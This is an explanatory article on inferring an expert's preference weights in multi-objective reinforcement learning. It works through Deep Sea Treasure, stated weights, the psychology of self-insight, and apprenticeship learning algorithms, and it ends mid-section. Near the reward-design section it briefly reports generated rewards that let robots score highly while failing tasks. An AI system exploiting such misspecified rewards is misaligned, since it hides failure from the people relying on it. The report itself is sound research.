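# Inferring an expert's preference weights from demonstrations in multi-objective reinforcement learning

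## Objectives, weights and demonstrations

Preference inference is the problem of working out how much an expert cares about each of several competing goals from what the expert does. A driver who slows down on a wet road gives up speed for safety. A reservoir operator who keeps the lake low in spring accepts less irrigation water in summer to reduce the risk of flooding. Both act roughly as if they had given each goal a numeric weight, though they may never have done so. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning ask whether a system can recover these weights by watching such people.

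### Rewards with more than one entry

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act through trial and error. At each step, the agent is in a state, such as a position on a map. It takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for every action. The agent searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

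The multi-objective version replaces the single number with a list. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the standard model: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards, and a reward function that returns a vector with one entry per objective. Only the last item differs from the ordinary case. An objective, then, is one of the quantities the expert cares about, with its own reward signal. Adding up the reward vectors that a policy can expect to collect gives its return vector,

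V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

which papers on learning from demonstrations often call "feature expectations".

Single numbers put all policies in order from worst to best. Vectors do not, since one policy may be faster and another safer. What survives is a partial order: a policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. To choose among the Pareto-optimal policies somebody has to supply a trade-off, and the usual form is a weighted sum (the literature says "linear scalarisation"),

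u = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_dV_d,

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. With the weights in hand nothing multi-objective remains. As *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes, maximising the weighted sum is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward w₁r₁ + … + w_dr_d.

Different policies may be best under different weights. Hayes and colleagues call the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights the convex hull, and a subset that still contains a best policy for every choice a convex coverage set. Every policy that is best for some choice of strictly positive weights is Pareto-optimal, but the reverse is not always true, and it is far from true in one well-known example.

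### Ten treasures

Most of the ideas in this field can be worked through by hand on a small environment called Convex Deep Sea Treasure. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) describes it in full. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves one square at a time up, down, left or right. Ten squares along the sea floor hold treasure, and the larger treasures are further away. Every move gives a reward of −1 on the time objective. The treasure objective gives zero reward until the submarine reaches a treasure, when it gives that treasure's value and the episode ends. Rewards are not discounted, so the return vector of a run is (−steps, treasure).

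The environment is simple for a sequential problem. In *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) count 60 reachable squares in the original grid and note that moves are deterministic. They also prove that bumping into a wall, or running out of time without finding anything, is never Pareto-optimal. A competent expert therefore only has to choose one of ten treasures and take a shortest route to it. Mannion and colleagues list the ten return vectors, from (−1, 1) for the nearest treasure to (−19, 124) for the furthest.

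Write w for the weight on treasure and 1 − w for the weight on time. A treasure of value T at a distance of n steps scores wT − (1 − w)n. Going on to the next treasure gains w times the extra treasure and costs 1 − w times the extra steps, and the two balance when

w = extra steps / (extra steps + extra treasure).

For instance, the treasure worth 86 takes one more step to reach than the treasure worth 78 and yields eight more units, so the best policy switches between them at a weight of 1/9, or 0.111. A weight at which the best policy changes is called a corner weight. Here the nine corner weights increase from one pair of neighbouring treasures to the next, so comparing neighbours is enough, and each treasure is the best choice over its own interval of weights.

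| Treasure | Steps | Best when w lies between | Same interval on a 0.01 grid | Treasure demanded per extra step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 and 0.057 | 0.00–0.05 | over 16.5 |
| 34 | 3 | 0.057 and 0.077 | 0.06–0.07 | 12 to 16.5 |
| 58 | 5 | 0.077 and 0.091 | 0.08–0.09 | 10 to 12 |
| 78 | 7 | 0.091 and 0.111 | 0.10–0.11 | 8 to 10 |
| 86 | 8 | 0.111 and 0.143 | 0.12–0.14 | 6 to 8 |
| 92 | 9 | 0.143 and 0.167 | 0.15–0.16 | 5 to 6 |
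| 112 | 13 | 0.167 and 0.2 | 0.17–0.20 | 4 to 5 |
| 116 | 14 | 0.2 and 0.333 | 0.21–0.33 | 2 to 4 |
| 122 | 17 | 0.333 and 0.5 | 0.34–0.50 | 1 to 2 |
| 124 | 19 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.51–1.00 | under 1 |

The fourth column comes from Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They use it to evaluate an inference method, counting an inferred weight as correct if it falls in the right interval. The column agrees with the formula in all ten rows. Two corner weights, 0.2 and 0.5, fall exactly on the grid of hundredths. Two treasures tie at each of these weights, and Lu and colleagues assign the weight to the smaller treasure.

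The intervals vary widely in width. The furthest treasure, worth 124, is best over more than half of the range, whereas the treasure worth 58 is best over a band only 0.014 wide. An expert who brings up 58 therefore reveals the weight almost exactly, while one who brings up 124 reveals little more than that a unit of treasure is worth at least as much as saving a step. Seven of the ten treasures have intervals below w = 0.2, so an error of a few hundredths there changes the destination, while an error of several tenths near the top of the range may not.

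All this depends on the treasure values, which Cassimon and colleagues warn vary between publications. In the original Deep Sea Treasure, the distances are the same but the values are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124. All ten choices are still Pareto-optimal. Mannion and colleagues trained agents at 100 evenly spaced weights in both versions. The agents found all ten policies in the convex version but only two in the original, those that reach the nearest and furthest treasures. By the formula above, the switch between those two comes at a weight of 18/141, or about 0.128. An expert who fetches the treasure worth 50 in the original version is making a defensible choice, but no weights make that choice optimal. The convex version is a clean but lenient test because it rules out such experts by construction.

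### What a weight means

The last column of the table expresses the weights as the least extra treasure an expert will accept for taking one more step, which is (1 − w)/w units for an expert with treasure weight w. At w = 0.1 this is nine units, so the expert goes past 58, because the next treasure offers ten units per step, and stops at 78, because the one after offers eight. Hayes and colleagues similarly define a weight as the amount that one unit of an objective contributes to the total, and they give market prices as the natural case of linear weights.

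The meaning of a preference weight depends on the units of its objective. Suppose somebody records treasure in tens, so that 78 becomes 7.8, and leaves the treasure weight at 0.1. Each extra step is now worthwhile only if it adds at least nine tens of treasure. No treasure offers that, so the best policy is to take the nearest one and stop. Restoring the old behaviour requires raising the weight to 10/19, about 0.53. The same tastes can give a treasure weight of 0.1 or 0.53 depending on the units, so a weight of 0.1 does not by itself mean that treasure matters little to the person.

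This causes trouble in practice because engineers routinely rescale objectives. *MOON-RL* (2026), a method for multi-objective design problems, uses simple scaling factors to bring the objectives to similar sizes, based on their ranges across a few feasible designs. On one problem the two factors are 0.1 and 20. This scaling sensibly keeps one objective from dominating the other, but it also makes a unit of one count 200 times as much as a unit of the other before anyone has expressed a preference.

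In *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) apply multi-objective reinforcement learning to a hybrid truck engine with six costs, including fuel, battery ageing and exhaust emissions. They prove that if the training method divides each objective by its own spread sᵢ before applying the weights wᵢ, the agent in effect optimises weights proportional to wᵢ/sᵢ. When the spreads all differ, this changes every preference except those that put all the weight on one objective. The spreads depend on the agent's current policy, so the distortion changes during training.

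The same arithmetic applies to the submarine when treasure and steps are divided by fixed scales, their maximums of 124 and 19, and then weighted equally. The effective treasure weight in the original units is 19/143, about 0.133, and the submarine fetches the treasure worth 86. With equal weights on the raw numbers, the treasures worth 122 and 124 tie, so "equal weights" describes two quite different experts depending on whether the objectives are scaled first.

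Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained language models to translate English into Japanese using the sum of an accuracy reward and a readability reward. The training method compares several outputs for the same prompt, and readability scores varied more among those outputs, so readability had more influence on training. For one Llama model, average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and one sample "translation" was plain English with no Japanese characters. When they divided each reward by its own spread before adding them, readability reached 0.69 and accuracy 0.66. A separate judge model preferred these translations to the untrained model's translations 69% of the time, against 36% for the unscaled sum.

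Ichihara and colleagues recommend rescaling, which Rownak and colleagues warn against. The two findings are compatible because rescaling sets an exchange rate between objectives. This is harmless in the translation task, where nobody had chosen an exchange rate between the two scores and the plain sum imposed an accidental one. The truck's costs were already on a common scale, and the weights referred to that scale, so rescaling them would override the existing exchange rate.

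The scale of the objectives is also a problem for learners that infer weights. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) describes a system that adjusts its weights after each choice a user makes between two explanations, and the size of the adjustment depends on the scale of each objective. One of the proposed remedies rescales by the largest value in the latest pair, so the unit may change from one question to the next. An inferred weight is usable only with the units in which the learner inferred it.

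### Running the problem backwards

The inverse problem is to infer the weights from the expert's behaviour. The learner knows the objectives and can score any run on each of them, but it does not know the weights. It also has one or more demonstrations, which are recorded runs of the expert doing the task. Lu and colleagues state two assumptions that most work shares: the demonstrations are optimal or close to it, and the expert's preferences alone determine the demonstrations' expected returns.

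In the treasure environment, the inverse problem can be solved by reading the table from left to right. If the expert's submarine collects treasure worth 78 in seven steps, the expert's treasure weight lies between 0.091 and 0.111. The weights in this interval are the compatible weights, meaning those under which the demonstration would be optimal. Seeing the expert repeat the trip would not narrow the interval, because every trip has the same return vector. A weight is identifiable if enough data would narrow it to a single value, so the treasure weight is not identifiable here.

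Suppose instead that the expert takes nine steps to reach the 78. No weights make that optimal, since nine steps are enough to reach the 92. The learner needs a model of mistakes to infer weights from such a run. The common choice is the noisy-expert model (or "Boltzmann rationality"), in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for whole runs, in which the probability of a run is proportional to exp(w·φ), where φ is the run's total on each objective.

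Shah and colleagues also describe the older, more general problem from which this one descends. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring the reward an agent pursues from its behaviour, and in its general form the whole reward function is unknown. On the treasure grid, that could mean 240 unknown numbers, one for each of four actions in each of 60 squares, while the weight problem has only one. General IRL is also badly underdetermined. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends a 1999 proof that a family of changes to a reward, known as potential shaping, always leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

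Knowing the objectives removes much of this freedom. Weights that sum to one cannot all be zero or all be doubled. The problem is not sharply separate from IRL, though, because many IRL methods also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which makes the mathematics nearly the same. Shah and colleagues, for example, model several experts who share one set of features and differ only in their private weights. The advantage also depends on the list of objectives being complete. A learner that lists only time and treasure cannot distinguish an expert who turns back early to save fuel from one who is in a hurry.

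Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, study a harder case in which the learner knows how many objectives there are but not how to measure them. An expert compares pairs of runs and may answer that neither is better because the objectives conflict. In their paper, "preference" means a judgment about two runs. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish that usage from their own, in which a preference is a weight vector over known objectives.

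The error in an inferred weight matters less than how much worse the resulting policy is for the expert. Utility loss measures this as the score of the best policy minus the score of the chosen one, both under the expert's true weights. For an expert with w = 0.15, the best trip fetches a treasure worth 92 and scores 6.15. A submarine trained on w = 0.13 fetches 86 and scores 6.10, a loss of 0.05. If it is trained on w = 0.6, it fetches 124 but scores only 2.45, a loss of 3.70.

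Researchers disagree about how to handle preference weights that nobody has written down. Some would have the expert state them, because the trade-off is the expert's to make. Others only try to match the expert's behaviour, since a policy with the same return vector is worth the same to the expert whatever the weights are. A third group, including Lu and colleagues, tries to infer the weights from demonstrations. A fourth argues that too many different weights are consistent with the demonstrations, so the learner must also ask the expert questions.

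## The view that experts should state their weights

The most direct way to learn an expert's weights is to ask for them. A reservoir authority could publish how much irrigation water it will give up for a given reduction in flood risk, and farmers and insurers could then dispute the figure. Weights inferred from the operators' past behaviour may include habits that no operator would defend. People who favour stated weights think somebody should be answerable for the trade-off, and a written number makes clear what that person decided. Stated weights can also be used before any demonstrations exist, as with a reservoir still under construction.

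Decision analysts have taken a similar approach since the 1960s. Ayton and Pascoe explain that these analysts break a complex decision into parts, which should protect people from information overload and let them consider more factors than they could by unaided intuition. In *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman report another argument, that investment analysts who have to turn vague opinions into explicit quantities open their reasoning to testing. Stated weights also let engineers use ordinary reinforcement learning without having to infer the weights first.

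### How decision analysts ask

Decision analysts use trade-off questions, which are better than asking "How important is treasure to you?" In a trade-off question of the kind Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 textbook, the analyst looks for two options that the expert finds equally good. Suppose one treasure worth 80 is eight steps away and another is 11 steps away. The analyst asks how much the second would have to be worth to be just as attractive. If the answer is 97, the expert will take three more steps for 17 more units of treasure, and the treasure weight is 3/(3 + 17), or 0.15.

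Swing weighting is less demanding. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) defines a swing weight as a judgment of how much an objective's range from worst to best matters relative to the ranges of the others. In Convex Deep Sea Treasure, the expert would compare raising the treasure from 1 to 124 with shortening the trip from 19 steps to one. If the expert gives the first improvement 100 points and the second 83, dividing the points by the ranges gives 100/123 = 0.81 per unit of treasure and 83/18 = 4.61 per step, which again comes to a treasure weight of 0.15. Any score from 74 to 87 for the shorter trip sends the submarine to the same treasure, the one worth 92, so the expert does not have to be exact.

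Both procedures attach the weight to definite quantities. Lu and colleagues imagine a portfolio manager who has no such quantities to refer to. The manager wants to put more weight on future profit than on low risk, but cannot tell whether the number should be 0.7 or 0.8. Lu and colleagues call setting weights this way unintuitive and observe that people usually resort to trial and error. Part of the difficulty is that the question does not specify the units of profit and risk. A better question may not be enough, because managers learn to balance risk and profit through practice, and much of what they know is tacit, meaning that they can apply it without being able to describe it.

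Dispoto, Restelli and Ventre (2026) take the same position in *Eliciting ESG Preferences for Reinforcement Learning-Based Portfolio Optimization*. Their system balances financial performance against sustainability ratings from three agencies. They consider it "highly unintuitive" for a manager to supply four exact weights, so the system has the manager compare portfolios instead. They tested it on language models standing in for managers. Neither they nor Lu and colleagues measured how well real managers can state their weights, but psychologists have run many experiments on how well people in general can do so.

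### Weights that barely respond to the range

Decision analysts usually rescale each objective so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. The weight on an objective should then grow or shrink with its range. Suppose an expert gives treasure 55% and time 45% when all ten treasures are available. With ranges of 123 units and 18 steps, this is a treasure weight of about 0.15 in the original units. If only the last four treasures remain, from 112 units at 13 steps to 124 units at 19 steps, the ranges shrink to 12 units and six steps. To express the same preferences, the expert should now give about 26% to treasure and 74% to time. If the expert repeats "55 and 45", the treasure weight in the original units becomes 0.38. The submarine then fetches 122 when it should have stopped at 112, which lowers utility by about 1.9.

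People do tend to give much the same weights when the ranges change. In a 1993 experiment, *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber varied the ranges and found that participants adjusted their weights less than the theory requires under both methods tested. On an index where 1 is full adjustment and 0 is none, their participants averaged 0.34, according to Monat, who collected the published results. Monat also cites Beattie and Baron, who in 1991 found no response to the range in five of six experiments.

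The wording of the question makes a large difference. Fischer compared three methods in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). By Monat's account, the index was 0.12 when participants rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 with trade-off questions. Fischer argued that people account for the range to the extent that the task makes them compare amounts of one attribute with amounts of another. This is good evidence that the decision analysts' procedures work better than simply asking for weights, although even the best of them fell short of full adjustment.

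Monat constructs an example in which incomplete adjustment changes the decision. A car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each, then considers three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Rescaling makes the $200 difference span the entire price scale. The cheapest car wins with 7.0 points out of 10, while the most expensive gets 3.0 despite being better in every other respect. Full adjustment would cut the weight on price to 0.18, and the most expensive car would win. At an index of 0.62, the level swing weighting reached in Fischer's experiments, the weight on price falls only to 0.51 and the cheapest car still wins, by 5.1 points to 4.9. Monat chose the numbers to show the problem and accepts that incomplete adjustment often leaves the decision unchanged.

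One defence of the participants is that they were answering a different and sensible question. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, concluded that people judge importance with a plausible range in mind and see no reason to revise the weight when an experimenter changes the options. If so, an analyst could keep the weights and apply them to a fixed scale. Monat recommends this approach, with the decision-maker setting the scale by naming the values that deserve the lowest and highest scores, regardless of the available options. However, the evidence for a stable private range is weak. Von Nitzsch and Weber also elicited weights over a range that participants found intuitive, and those weights were no better than the others.

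In Fischer's results, the three methods produced different answers from similar people, although they are meant to measure the same quantity. The psychologist Amos Tversky describes a large body of evidence that methods of questioning that should be equivalent lead to systematically different responses. He explains this by saying that people partly construct their preferences while answering. An expert who does so has no exact weight to report, and the number they give depends partly on how the analyst asked.

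Supporters of stated weights can accept this. A reservoir authority that works out its exchange rate during a careful interview has still made a decision, and others can hold the authority to it. But such a weight is a commitment about how to act in future and may not describe how the operators have been acting.

### Comparing stated weights with decisions

A separate question is whether people can describe their own past decisions. Psychologists test this by fitting a statistical model to the decisions. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks from 11 published factors, then worked out how each broker had used the factors. For both brokers, the influence of one factor depended heavily on the level of another, so no single list of weights could fully describe how either of them judged stocks.

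By 1971, when Slovic and Lichtenstein published their review *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing*, researchers had conducted several hundred studies of how people use information in judgment. *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) describes how researchers in that period usually tested self-knowledge. Participants made a long series of judgments and then stated how heavily they had weighted each piece of information. Researchers compared these stated weights with weights from a linear regression. The two often matched poorly, which encouraged the belief that people do not know their own weights.

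Reilly and Doherty questioned that conclusion in two studies, in 1989 and 1992. The later one, *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, supports the view that people can often recognise the weights fitted to their judgments even when they cannot state them. An engineer could therefore show an expert several sets of weights and ask which is theirs, though the expert can only recognise a set that the engineer has included.

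The older tests also had a technical weakness. Rakow (2014) points out in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that they compare two reconstructions, one from a person's decisions and one from the person's description. A mismatch may mean the person lacks insight, but it may also mean the researcher fitted the wrong model or asked for the description in the wrong form. For example, someone who picks the cheapest acceptable flat will look confused if the researcher insists on a weight for every feature.

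Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked members of the US public to make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then to report their weights. The researchers fitted several decision rules to each person's choices, including shortcuts such as considering only one attribute. A plain weighted sum best described only 40% of participants. The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

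They then showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights accurately. The observers were less accurate than the participants, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their weights that an observer cannot easily infer from their choices. The study measured accuracy against a computer model fitted to the choices, so this result does not count against inferring weights by computer.

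These are the best results so far for people's ability to state weights, but they don't show that people can do it accurately enough for reinforcement learning. Training depends on the ratios between weights, which can be wrong even when the correlation is high. Suppose the true weights on three objectives are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and an expert states 0.24, 0.32 and 0.44. The correlation is a perfect 1.0, yet the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest has dropped from 6 to less than 2. The participants had also just made 100 choices after being told to notice how they were choosing, so a portfolio manager who has to name weights before the system has produced anything is in a worse position.

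Cash and Oppenheimer worry that such long series of choices tire people and push them towards simple rules, which might help explain why so many of the home renters used one attribute. In their own method, participants make only 14 choices, each among three homes. In a later study using the same general approach, they found that people who knew their weights better were more satisfied with their choices. They regard this finding as suggestive, but it is a reason to think that the knowledge is useful as well as measurable.

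### Engineers who write reward weights

Engineers who write reward functions by hand routinely have to state weights, so their record is a test of this view. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight sanity checks to rewards from published research on self-driving cars and found nearly all the rewards flawed. Of the ten papers they examined closely, only one fully specified its learning problem. That weakens the argument from transparency, because outsiders cannot audit a weight without knowing what it multiplies and how long the rewards accumulate. All eight teams that replied to questions about their methods had arrived at their rewards by trial and error.

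Tuning weights by trial and error is different from stating a preference. The engineer picks some weights, trains a car, watches it drive and changes the weights until the driving looks right, so the final weights are the ones at which the search stopped. The engineer applies their real preference when watching the car, much as Reilly and Doherty's participants recognised weights that they could not produce.

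In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) observed this search directly. They cite a 2023 study by Booth and colleagues as evidence that even four reward weights are hard to tune in a small environment. Their task was Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing whose reward is a weighted sum of eight features on very different scales. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners, all with advanced degrees, watched 15 pairs of video clips and saw which landing in each pair an expert preferred. They then adjusted the eight weights until they were satisfied that the reward matched the expert's preferences.

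Five participants saw only the total reward for each clip under their current weights. The other six also saw a score for how well those weights reproduced the expert's choices. Leaving ties aside, the score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so agreement on 12 pairs out of 15 scores 0.6. Muslimani and colleagues trained agents on everyone's final weights. Agents from the first group landed on the pad 20% of the time, and agents from the second group 63%. The groups were small and the standard errors were close to 20 percentage points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The difference in effort is clearer, as participants changed their weights 50 times on average without the score and 44 times with it.

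Turning a preference into eight numbers was itself hard for the participants, even though their profession involves doing so. Poor self-knowledge cannot explain the difficulty, because the preference was somebody else's and they had examples of it in front of them.

Some engineers now delegate the task to language models, which write a reward function, train a policy on it and revise the function based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods and notes that their rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. Most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients, so the models use the same trial and error as the engineers, but faster. They also make similar mistakes. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports a test on 20 robotic manipulation tasks in which 21% of the rewards from one leading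 method gave the robot no useful signal to learn from, and another 10% let it score highly while failing the task.

Some of these failures are not caused by the weights. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also examines the rewards supplied with a benchmark for humanoid robots. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. A simple script that made the robot hop while facing backwards scored about as well. Better weights may not help if the list of objectives omits how the robot should move.

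A stated weight can still be useful to a learner that does not take it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, interpreted in light of the environment it was written for. For example, an engineer whose true treasure weight is 0.15 might type 0.16. In the standard treasure environment, the submarine still fetches the treasure worth 92, which is correct, so the engineer has no reason to change the number. On a new map with an extra treasure worth 103 at 11 steps, a submarine that takes 0.16 literally goes on to the new treasure, while the engineer would have preferred it to stop at 92. The paper's method would instead infer that the true weight could be anywhere between about 0.143 and 0.167, since all weights in that range produce the behaviour the engineer saw and accepted.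 The learner can then act cautiously where those weights would lead to different behaviour.

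## The view that matching the expert is enough

If the learner only needs to do as well as the expert, nobody has to state or infer the expert's weights. For example, a submarine that brings back the same treasure as the expert's in the same number of steps is worth exactly as much to the expert, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this observation into an algorithm with a guarantee. They did not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for driving well, and thought it was easier to demonstrate good driving.

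### Why the weights drop out

Write V_E for the expert's return vector and V for the learner's. Under weights w, their scores differ by w·V − w·V_E, which equals w·(V − V_E). A product of this kind is never larger than the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together, so

|w·V − w·V_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖V − V_E‖.

Non-negative weights that sum to one form a vector of length at most one, so if the learner's return vector is within ε of the expert's, its score is within ε of the expert's under every such set of weights, including the true one. For instance, if a submarine's average returns differ from the expert's by 0.3 steps and 0.4 units of treasure, the distance between them is 0.5, and the submarine's utility is at most 0.5 below the expert's. This bound can be calculated without knowing the expert's weights.

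Matching also works for experts who make mistakes, because the demonstration doesn't have to be optimal. No preference weights make it optimal to take nine steps to fetch the treasure worth 78, but a learner can still match the return vector of an expert who does so.

### The projection algorithm

The remaining problem is to find a policy whose return vector matches the expert's. Abbeel and Ng do this by repeatedly solving ordinary reinforcement learning problems. Their simpler method, the projection algorithm, tracks V̄, the average return vector of a mixture of policies.

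1. Choose any policy and set V̄ to its return vector.
2. Compute w = V_E − V̄, the direction from the mixture to the expert. Stop if its length is at most ε.
3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward with weights w, and call its return vector V′.
4. Draw a line through V̄ and V′, move V̄ to the point on the line nearest to V_E, and go back to step 2.

The new point is V̄ + λ(V′ − V̄), where λ lies between 0 and 1. The learner can achieve it by randomly choosing, at the start of each run, to follow the new policy with probability λ or the old mixture with probability 1 − λ.

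Suppose the expert fetches the treasure worth 86 in eight steps, and the submarine is limited to the ten direct trips. It starts with the nearest treasure, whose return vector is (−1, 1). The direction from there to the expert is (−7, 85), which mainly rewards treasure, so the best trip is the longest one, with return (−19, 124). The point nearest the expert on the line between the two trips is (−13.3, 85.2), which the submarine reaches by making the long trip 68% of the time. On average, this mix fetches almost the right amount of treasure but takes over five steps too many. The new direction is (5.3, 0.8), which gives a treasure weight of 0.128 when the two numbers are scaled to sum to one. The best trip under that weight fetches the treasure worth 86, which matches the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops.

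The weight of 0.128 is compatible with this expert partly by luck. If the expert fetches 92 instead, the second round again produces 0.128, and the next three rounds produce 0.54, 0.18 and 0.04. None of these four weights is in the compatible range of 0.143 to 0.167, yet the distance to the expert drops from 91 to about 3. The weights indicate the direction in which the mixture still has to move and are not successive estimates of what the expert wants.

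Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* treats the "reward function" in each round as a classifier that separates the expert from every policy found so far, and reinforcement learning as the search for a policy that the classifier would label as the expert's. This description applies most directly to Abbeel and Ng's other method, which replaces step 2 with a search for the weights under which the expert beats all earlier policies by the widest margin. That search is the same calculation as training a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier.

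Abbeel and Ng prove that both methods stop after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. They also bound the number of demonstrations needed to estimate V_E. For two objectives, their formula gives about 1,750 demonstrations to keep the error within a tenth of the largest possible return with 95% confidence. This is a worst case, and their experiments needed far fewer. On a 128-by-128 grid with 64 regions, each its own objective, the learner came close to the expert after a few demonstrations. A program that copied the expert's actions in squares it had seen and moved at random elsewhere needed far more demonstrations.

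In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, one of the two demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including one that hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds of learning, they inspected the resulting policies and picked one for each style. The learner reproduced all five styles. In one style, the driver kept to the right lane and left the road only to avoid hitting cars. The driver was off the road on the right 29% of the time and the learner 26%, yet the learned weight on being there was slightly positive, as if the driver valued it for its own sake. Abbeel and Ng find the weights generally sensible but point out that their theory guarantees nothing about them.

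### A game against the worst weights

A learner that matches the expert also matches the expert's mistakes. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, observe that the guarantee has two sides, so the learner does almost as well as the expert but also almost as badly. They replace matching with a game. The learner picks a policy, or a mixture of policies, and an adversary picks the weights that make it look worst against the expert. The value of the game is

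v* = max over policies, min over weights, of (w·V − w·V_E),

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one.

The game's value cannot be negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same if the learner moves second, and a learner who already knows the weights can always find a policy at least as good as the expert's. The value is positive when some mixture of policies beats the expert on every objective.

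One expert takes nine steps to fetch 78, which can be done in seven. The learner's best reply is to fetch 78 directly on seven trips out of nine and 86 on the other two. This saves 1.78 steps and gains 1.78 units of treasure on average, so the learner beats the expert by 1.78 under any weights, whereas projection would have reproduced the two wasted steps.

Solving the game directly is impractical because the number of possible policies is enormous. Syed and Schapire use a multiplicative-weights algorithm instead. The adversary starts with equal weights on all d objectives. In each of N rounds, the learner finds the best policy for the current weights, and the adversary then multiplies each weight by β^G, where

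G = [2 + (1 − γ)(Vᵢ − V_E,ᵢ)] / 4 and β = 1 / (1 + √(2 ln d / N)).

Since β is less than one, a larger G shrinks an objective's weight more. G is larger on objectives where the learner is ahead of the expert and smaller where it is behind, so after the weights are rescaled to sum to one, weight moves towards the objectives where the learner is behind. With two objectives and 100 rounds, suppose the learner is behind by 0.4 on treasure and ahead by 0.4 on time, with both differences already multiplied by 1 − γ. The treasure weight then rises from 0.5 to about 0.506. At the end, the learner chooses one of the N policies at random for each run.

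With enough rounds and demonstrations, the resulting policy scores at least w·V_E + v* − ε under the true weights, with high probability. The number of rounds grows with ln d, where d is the number of objectives, while the bound for projection grows with d ln d. Going from two objectives to 64 multiplies the number of rounds by six and the projection bound by 192.

The adversary chooses the weights in this algorithm. In the example above, it settles on a treasure weight of 1/9, at which fetching 78 and fetching 86 are equally good. But the expert's true weight might be 0.15, in which case the best trip fetches 92 and the expert made a mistake. When the expert makes no mistakes, the value of the game is zero and the adversary's best weights are compatible with the demonstration, which helps explain why other researchers have used such algorithms to estimate weights. However, all compatible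 weights are equally good for the adversary, so it has no reason to choose the expert's own.

Syed and Schapire compared the two algorithms in a driving simulator with objectives for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and was indifferent to collisions, hitting cars 1.1 times per second. The projection learner did the same, while the game learner drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The projection learner copied this behavior, while the game learner drove at medium speed without collisions, as it did when it had no expert.

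The improvement comes from the designers specifying in advance that speed is good and collisions are bad. If they are unsure whether an objective is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise including it twice, once with its sign reversed. Doing this for every objective forces the value of the game to zero, and the algorithm goes back to merely matching the expert. The game therefore suits a clumsy expert, while projection suits one with unusual tastes, and a demonstration alone may not show which kind of expert produced it.

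### Menus built from several experts

A single demonstration gives the learner one trade-off to copy. If several experts make different trade-offs, a system can offer users a range of policies to choose from, again without asking anyone for a weight.

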